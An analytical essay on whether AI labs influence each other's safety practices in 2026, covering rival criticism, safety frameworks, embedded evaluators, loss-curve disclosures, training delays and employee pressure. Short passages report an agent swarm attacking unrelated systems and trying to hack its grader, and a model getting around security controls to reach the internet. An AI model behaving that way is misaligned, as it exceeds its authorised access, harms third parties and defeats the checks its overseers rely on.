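Labs can also use criticism to discourage safety practices. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI boasted that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence" or switch users to another model. This was apparently aimed at Anthropic, whose Fable 5 passes some risky requests to a weaker model. The same card gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero on a hacking test because it had refused to take part. A customer could have concluded from this that the more cautious model was worse. A month later, in the Grok 4.6 card, xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, from tests without safeguards.

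### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Amodei took a different approach to a competitor's failure in the September 2026 essay on pacing, which discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work.

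Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier lab should act as though OpenAI's incident had been its own. As a competitor, he could easily have argued instead that OpenAI was uniquely careless.

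Nuclear utilities took a similar view after Three Mile Island. Amodei's approach also makes retaliation less likely, because OpenAI gains little by pointing out incidents at Anthropic that Amodei has already pointed out.

But such a warning barely punishes anyone. A customer who believes that every lab has the same problem has no reason to leave OpenAI for a rival. If criticism works by making one company lose sales or recruits, spreading the blame across the industry removes most of its effect. Amodei's essay could still change what labs do, without enforcing anything, by persuading their leaders that they face the same danger. Persuasion may work better for an accident than for a deliberate decision to publish nothing.

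### Why people discount a rival's criticism

A lab might win a competitor's customers by calling it unsafe, so listeners have reason to wonder whether the lab would make that claim even if the claim were false.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careless. A rival would criticise the lab in 60% of cases if it were careless and in 40% if it were careful, because the criticism helps the rival's sales either way. On hearing the criticism, the customer should raise the estimate only to

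0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%.

If an independent evaluator would criticise a careless lab as often as a rival would, but a careful lab in only 6% of cases, the same calculation gives a 91% chance that a criticised lab is careless. The evaluator's criticism would therefore do far more damage to the lab's reputation than the rival's, even if both used the same words.

Some people in the industry think the leading labs warn about AI for commercial reasons. Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, the company the EU chose to build an open-source frontier model. In September 2026 Sharka accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. Sharka argued that the technology had reached a plateau and that labs train their models to produce alarming behaviour. Sharka also argued that talk of doom supports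 the companies' valuations before they sell shares to the public, and gives them time to build AI that lives up to the hype.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears are real and come from private tests of models that Sharka has never seen. Outsiders can't check all of this, but the claim of a plateau is wrong. Grok 4.6, for example, completed 65.9% of the tasks on a demanding software-engineering test in August 2026, compared with 54.0% for the model xAI had released a month earlier. Sharka's accusation also deserves the same skepticism as any other rival's, since Domyn sells a product that competes with the American labs.

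The charge of self-interest is more plausible when it concerns laws. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026), Stokel-Walker pointed out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial advantage. A strict safety law could shut those competitors out of the American market. This conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who gain nothing either way, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, because a lab can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it.

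Critics can gain credibility by saying things that hurt their own side. After a colleague resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with some of the colleague's warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

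Sharka would presumably treat the 10% figure as more hype, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. The admission that a plan is missing is much harder to read as advertising, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab and Hubinger was telling its customers and recruits that it had not solved the problem it was founded to work on. Admitting a specific failure is better evidence of sincerity than giving a general warning about the technology.

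Actions can be even more convincing if they would cost a careless lab more than a careful one. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a lab. Letting in embedded evaluators might cost a careful lab $5 million in staff time, but a careless lab would lose $100 million when the evaluators reported their findings. Only the careful lab gains by inviting them, so outsiders can infer from the invitation, but not from a press release, that the lab is careful.

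Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators is partly a signal of this kind. Its strength depends on whether the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings and whether Anthropic could send them away. If governments made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei wants, the largest companies could most easily afford them. A smaller competitor could therefore accept that Anthropic is sincere and still suspect that the proposal would help Anthropic commercially.

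The critic's motives matter less when anyone can check the complaint. Barak worked for a competitor with a patchy record, but any journalist could confirm in a few minutes that Grok 4 had no system card. Marks's stronger claim, that xAI had done nothing to assess safety before release, was harder to check. Hendrycks denied it, and people outside the company had to decide which of two interested parties to believe.

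## Do labs adopt the safety practices of their rivals?

Labs often copy one another's safety practices without anyone having to complain, and they have become quicker at it. In 2023 OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did. In 2026 it matched a promise by Anthropic after a day, and Anthropic published a kind of data 12 days after OpenAI had. In each case the lab that followed had to produce only a document, a promise or a chart. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced something more expensive, a delay to its next big training run, and no rival is known to have matched it in the following five days.

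### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

No frontier lab had a safety framework until Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic borrowed the policy's numbered levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at higher levels would need tighter security and stronger limits on use, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. ARC Evals, a testing group that later renamed itself METR, had helped develop this kind of policy and was urging every lab to adopt one. The other labs published their own frameworks over the next two years.

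| Lab | Date of framework | Time after Anthropic's | Official event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | Seoul summit, 21–22 May 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Nearly 17 months | Summit in France, 10–11 February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version on 20 August 2025 | 17 months, then 23 months | Summit in France, then EU duties from 2 August 2025 |

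OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each adopted the basic design of Anthropic's framework, which came first. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and promised not to release one that still rated high after safeguards. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" that would trigger extra protection. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

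But the dates suggest that the labs published only partly because their rivals had. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta had agreed in Seoul to publish by the summit in France, and did so a week before it. xAI released its draft the same month. For Meta and xAI, the promise to governments explains the timing better than anything Anthropic did.

Governments may still have been passing on pressure that began with Anthropic. Three labs already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and the other signatories committed to much the same thing. California's legislators similarly called frameworks an industry best practice later on, and then made them compulsory. If Anthropic's example influenced Meta at all, it probably did so through the summit, and Meta might have taken even longer without a deadline.

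The frameworks also demanded little of the labs at first, because each lab chose its own thresholds and the models of the time were well short of any that would have stopped a release. A promise to pause becomes hard to keep only when a model gets close to a threshold. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), a critique by a former Anthropic team leader, notes that Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

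### A promise matched in a day

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing. He proposed that frontier labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could do only the first alone, and it committed to that immediately. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step because no one could trust a later promise to slow down without a way to verify it.

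According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a day, Altman called the proposal a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same and share more soon. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI.

Altman's reply is unusually direct evidence of one lab influencing another, since he named Amodei and agreed with him. It also marked a change from June, when Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI wanted democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, Altman was saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*,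 2026).

In between, though, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems in the incident involving Hugging Face, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Then, on 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. Altman therefore had reasons to speak about safety that week even if Amodei had written nothing, but Amodei's essay probably explains why Altman chose embedded evaluators in particular.

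Promising a practice is also much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported in November. Whether OpenAI has matched Anthropic depends on how much OpenAI's evaluators can see and whether they can publish unfavorable findings, and a post on social media isn't enough to establish either.

### What the White House Accord added

Google and Meta joined in on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, by signing the White House Accord. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

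Advocating a step is weaker than taking it, and the deadlines that followed in December were for external auditors and minimum internal standards rather than embedded evaluators. An auditor can study records that the company supplies and then leave, while an embedded evaluator stays on site as the company trains its next model. A lab could therefore meet both deadlines without matching what Anthropic had promised.

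The Accord drew in companies that Amodei's essay alone might not have persuaded. But the request came from the White House, which can reward or punish these companies in ways that Anthropic can't, so their signatures are poor evidence of peer pressure. As with the Seoul commitments, officials took up an idea already circulating among the labs and set a deadline for the slower ones.

### The exchange of loss curves

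OpenAI acted first, on 22 November, when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Let *u* be the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *u* over a long passage, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. If a model always gives the right piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is 1.39. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2 and the loss to 0.69.

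OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code held out of their training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Labs usually guard such numbers because they show how well a company's data and training methods work. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In that sentence he linked the word "shared" to Amodei's September essay, so Anthropic's example may have influenced this step too. Zarkesh called the disclosure an olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

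Other people soon pointed out that Anthropic had not done the same. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped that other companies would follow. On 30 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Google to publish its own figures and on Anthropic to either publish its figures or explain why the measure was poor.

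Anthropic did both four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and wrote that he was "responding in kind". The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

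Kaplan's explanation makes this the clearest case of matching so far. A rival's action put Anthropic in an awkward position, and Anthropic then did the same thing, citing the rival's action as its reason. Anthropic also had other motives. It had listed on the stock market in November, and the chart showed investors an unreleased model well ahead of the best one on sale.

Any safety benefit from publishing a curve depends on what labs do with the numbers. Publishing it could also speed up the race, if a lab sees its rival improving seven times as fast as before and decides to hurry.

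### Common limits and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki wanted the labs to use loss to set what he called common limits. As Kaplan describes the idea, each lab would adopt a limit based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to train a model past it until the lab could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone. It could then proceed to the next limit. Altman hoped the whole field would agree to this, and presented it as a way to carry out the White House Accord.

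Loss has one clear advantage over computing power, the measure that California's SB 53 uses, because it reflects improvements in training methods that let a lab build a stronger model with the same computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing to train than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

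But Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would miss everything that happens in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and gets rewards for doing well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's examples, all OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. The limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

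Kaplan also thought labs could cheat very easily. A lab could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay under the limit. A common limit would give the labs an exact standard, but rivals could rarely tell whether a lab had really kept to it.

His remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes a related problem that Anthropic raised. A lab waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train, then advance quickly once it was free to continue.

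Mowshowitz adds that losses aren't comparable between companies. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, and labs also cut text into pieces of different sizes, which changes how hard each piece is to predict. Two models with a loss of 0.5, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, could differ greatly in strength. A lab could still limit itself using its own curve, but its rivals would have to trust it to choose a limit as strict as theirs.

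Kaplan proposed that labs also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. Zarkesh doubts that shared tests of capability and alignment would be practical, because the ways models fail are getting harder to measure.

The two companies therefore matched each other on disclosure and disagreed about the limit. Kaplan's objections are good, and a limit on loss alone would be a poor rule. But the limit is also the part that would require a lab to give something up. Zarkesh expects each lab to favour a rule that suits its own position, and suspects that OpenAI may have thought a limit on loss would favour OpenAI. People in the industry had already discussed other schemes. Altman described three of them to his staff in October, according to The Information's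 *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that getting all the labs to agree would be hard.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He argued that six weeks is a lot when the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A lab with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz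 (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The essay also introduced an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

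Anthropic trains new models quickly, so even a two-week wait could slow its research. The three unreleased models on its loss curve are about six or seven weeks apart on average. If all of them counted as advancing the frontier, the wait would take up nearly a third of the time between one model and the next. Anthropic could keep using the older model in the meantime, so research would not stop.

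Amodei asked for the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the labs' positions. The voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much of a burdensome practice even a willing lab will adopt while its rivals remain free to ignore it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before crossing a threshold. They did not offer a waiting period or a delay like Anthropic's. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly attributed Google's faster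 releases to AI's growing role in AI development, which Amodei wanted to slow.

Labs had slowed training before, in response to incidents with their own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic became the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in some advanced training. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and followed incidents with its models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Nothing suggests that either company paused because the other had. The November delay was unusual because no incident had prompted it.

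Five days is too short to conclude that no other lab will follow. OpenAI took three months to write a safety framework, and a lab might delay a training run without announcing it.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether one lab had matched another's safety practice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The question is fair, because the loss curve published four days later includes a new and much stronger model from November. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Moving 100 people to other work is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, which suggests that the delay was at least partly real.

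### What spreads quickly?

Putting the first response to each step side by side shows how much the speed of matching varied.

| Practice | First lab | First response by a rival | Time taken | What the response required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI published its own | 3 months | Writing a policy with thresholds it chose itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same | 1 day | A public statement |
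| Loss curve | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic published its own | 12 days | Releasing data it already had |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic, November 2026 | None known by 5 December | – | Losing weeks in the race |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, November 2026 | None known by 5 December | – | Slower research after every major model |

The practices that labs matched were all easy for outsiders to see, and they improved a lab's reputation without delaying its next model. This fits the theory of sanctions reasonably well, because a lab will do something that takes little effort to avoid even a small embarrassment.

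The loss curves fit this pattern less neatly. They contained some of the most sensitive information the labs had, yet Anthropic published its own within two weeks of OpenAI. By then it had seen OpenAI's curve, so publishing only made the two companies equally exposed, and its silence had become conspicuous. Secrets may be easier to match than delays, since a lab that follows its rival in revealing a secret gets information in return, while a lab that delays training gains nothing if its rival keeps going.

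The steps that rivals didn't match were both burdensome and hard to verify. If OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait, customers could not check that it was complying, so it would earn little credit for the sacrifice. These cases therefore can't show whether the burden or the difficulty of verification deters rivals.

In September, OpenAI said it was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. Anthropic listed its shares in November. This suggests that rivals may not copy a step even when it is costly and easy to see. It is at best a partial test, because a company may postpone a listing for financial reasons and Anthropic never accepted that waiting would make anyone safer.

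Even where labs matched a rival's safety practices, nobody knows what would have happened to a lab that refused, such as whether OpenAI would have lost recruits or customers if it had ignored Amodei's proposal in September. The spread of these practices is therefore weaker evidence that peer pressure works than a lab suffering for not adopting them would be.

### Amodei's case for leading by example

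Anthropic's founders expected rivals to copy it, and Amodei's second essay explains why. A careful company at the frontier can publish safety methods that others use. Its practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei concludes that such a company can make everyone's AI less dangerous than it would be without the company.

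He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because rivals respond to many uncoordinated decisions by recruits, customers and journalists, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought was right. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the record more mixed, with some costly and admirable decisions and some very disappointing ones.

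The spread of safety frameworks and Altman's promise about evaluators both support Amodei's account. The loss curves do too, although in that case Anthropic followed a rival. A race to the top doesn't need one virtuous leader if any lab can adopt a practice that others then match. But the account lacks an example of a rival accepting a delay because Anthropic had accepted one.

### Does the leader also speed up the race?

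Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A lab has more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is ahead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Rivals that see a better model work harder to catch up, which leaves everyone less time for safety research.

Whether the leader does more good than harm depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose that rivals copying its safety practices cuts the overall risk by a fraction *r*, and that the faster race raises it by a fraction *a*. The leader reduces risk on balance only if

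(1 − *r*) × (1 + *a*) < 1.

If copying cuts the risk by 20%, the lab reduces risk overall as long as acceleration raises it by less than 25%. If acceleration raises it by 30%, the risk is 4% higher than if the lab had never joined the race (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). No one has measured either effect. Amodei can point to frameworks and evaluators as evidence that copying reduces risk, but a framework that never stops a dangerous release reduces it very little. His critics can't measure how much risk the lab's acceleration adds either, since OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway.

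Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses Amodei's own words to argue that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety. That is a bad trade if the leading labs' safety practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could have set an example from second place.

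Amodei argues that a lab's example has less influence when the lab trails the leaders. That's plausible, since customers and recruits focus most on the leader. But the practices that have spread most clearly so far are documents and disclosures. A lab can set an example by publishing those without having the best model, as long as it is good enough that people compare its rivals with it. Delaying a release is different, because a trailing lab that slows down may look as if it is falling behind.

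### Zarkesh on distrust

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including the evaluators and the training delay, and calls its founding premise sincere, but doubts that the world is better off because the company exists. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

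The letter mainly argues that motivated reasoning shapes Anthropic's view of its rivals. Anthropic justifies staying ahead largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens as the company's opinion of its rivals improves, so the company and its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh says this bias was hard to notice from inside, among intelligent and well-meaning colleagues who shared it.

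RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic by supposing that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic gets to powerful AI first and 60% of the time if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake, but that conclusion depends heavily on this distrust of rivals. As an illustration, say that staying in the race raises Anthropic's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points, but the added hurry makes a good outcome 5 points less likely whoever wins. Staying then gains 0.3 × (80 − 60) = 6 points and loses 5, so it is just worth it. If the figure for rivals is 75% instead, staying gains only 1.5 points and does more harm than good.

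The answer therefore depends on Anthropic's opinion of its rivals, and Zarkesh argues that Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of them. Anthropic's distrust may still be correct. Amodei used to work at OpenAI and knows its leaders well, and trusting a careless competitor could make things worse.

Distrust also affects whether labs can lead one another by example. In the game that Askell and colleagues analysed, with a moderate sanction for cheating, a lab keeps to a norm only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If OpenAI would keep to a common limit 70% of the time, but Anthropic puts the chance at 40%, Anthropic will refuse an arrangement that would have worked. Embedded evaluators would help by giving each side better evidence. Zarkesh warns that evaluators can't remove the distrust, because every agreement leaves judgement calls, and each lab has to believe the others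 are trying to honour the agreement's spirit.

The letter also warns that there will be reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing the frontier, and that even Anthropic may find it hard to separate those arguments from its own commercial interests. In an article that appeared eight days after Zarkesh first published the letter, Kaplan returned OpenAI's gesture and said he was eager to work on shared measures, which suggests that Anthropic can respond to a rival's example. He also gave three reasonable arguments against OpenAI's proposal. They would be good arguments whoever made them, and Zarkesh too had called pretraining loss a very rough guide to the harm a model can do. A better test of Anthropic's trust in its rivals will come if OpenAI accepts the extra measures Kaplan asked for and the resulting limit would stop a Claude model first.

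## Do employees carry pressure from one lab to another?

Amodei's case for leading by example depends heavily on recruiting. A lab can ignore a rival's criticism, but it still has to hire people, and some of them may care how it behaves.

### How a lost recruit becomes a sanction

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them could work at any of the leading labs. When a lab breaks a norm that these people care about, some candidates turn down its offers and some staff leave. Those who stay may lose enthusiasm or spend time arguing with management. The lab has to pay more to fill positions or settle for weaker candidates, while the people it lost strengthen its competitors. If executives connect these losses to the breach, they have a reason to correct it.

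Any of these steps can fail. Candidates may never hear about the breach, or may care more about pay, and executives may not learn why someone turned down an offer.

The financial pressure that recruits can put on a lab is also limited. Suppose a lab wants to hire 200 researchers this year, and each one it loses to a rival costs it $3 million on average. If 5% refuse because the lab doesn't publish system cards, it loses $30 million, which is more than the $20 million it saved by not publishing in the earlier example. But if the lab stands to gain $1 billion by refusing to delay a release, recruits can't make a delay worthwhile, because even if all 200 turned the lab down, it would lose only $600 million. The $3 million average understates the loss for a few people, since losing the leader of a large training run could set a lab back by weeks.

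### What Amodei tells new recruits

In the second pacing essay, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice. He asks recruits who accept an offer to name that practice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

Amodei has seen many hiring decisions, so his account deserves some weight. But it is one executive's recollection, and he gives no count and names neither the practices nor the companies. He also has no comparison group, such as practices that recruits never mentioned, and a rival might have become interested anyway because of an accident or a coming law. Recruits also have a reason to flatter a new boss, and someone who joined for the shares may well credit the safety work. Even if his account is accurate, a company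 can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

Amodei's account also leaves out the candidates who turned Anthropic down. A researcher who prefers OpenAI because it offers more computing power or fewer restrictions sends Anthropic an equally clear message. Recruiting pushes labs towards whatever scarce researchers want, which includes other things besides safety.

A better test would be to ask everyone with offers from two labs why they chose one, and then check whether the lab they turned down was more likely to change the practices they named than its other practices. The labs could easily collect this information, but they have little reason to publish it.

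### Who has moved, and why?

The public evidence is mostly individual cases, many of which have benefited Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). In 2024 the safety researcher Jan Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also joined Anthropic. Leike said safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that by that August, about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months.

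Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of the others who had left shared his view that the company was close to building artificial general intelligence and wasn't ready for it. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported that Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads, also left in January 2026.

After these losses, OpenAI closed several of its safety teams, whereas Amodei's account of recruiting pressure predicts that it would have strengthened them. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and it disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has defended a later reorganisation as a way to build safety into its main research work, so having fewer separate teams doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. Still, OpenAI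 doesn't appear to have changed course to win its researchers back. It may have felt that it could release products without them, in which case losing as many of the people who train its models would have hurt it much more.

Researchers also move for other reasons and in other directions. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study how to monitor models. By July 2026 Schulman had left Anthropic and was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a start-up. In January 2026 three members of its founding team had returned to OpenAI (Fortune (2026)), and nothing suggests that safety was the reason. Because researchers can change labs so easily, their threats to leave are credible, but executives can also dismiss a resignation in protest as ordinary turnover.

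### Letters across company lines

Employees can also put pressure on labs without changing jobs. On 28 July 2026, staff at several rival labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

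akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day:

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| All others | 18 |
| **Total** | **1,134** |

The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. All the companies outside the top four, including xAI, supplied at most 18 names on the first day.

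The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement was valuable mainly because it showed each lab's staff what their counterparts thought. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in China and the US see that the others also want to slow down. In the game that Askell and colleagues analysed, this knowledge would raise *t*, a lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will keep to the norm.

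The statement barely worked as a sanction, though. No signatory threatened to leave, and it put little pressure on executives because they had signed it themselves. OpenAI also issued its own statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race, while a colleague in robotics, Dylan Moore, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had signed by name.

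Earlier letters had asked more of employers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War that their own employers were reportedly negotiating to accept. The signatories accused officials of trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Defending a limit that a rival lab had set, when their own companies could profit by abandoning it, is much closer to peer pressure than asking a government for help.

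### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he announced his departure on X on 8 September, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

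Coxon's warning about extinction drew an unusually fast response. Evan Hubinger publicly backed it, and other colleagues called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to act (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published the first pacing essay, in which he promised embedded evaluators.

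The resignation probably affected when Amodei published, but it's less likely to explain what he proposed. People at the labs had been discussing pacing since at least July, and the plan for evaluators must have taken more than four days to work out.

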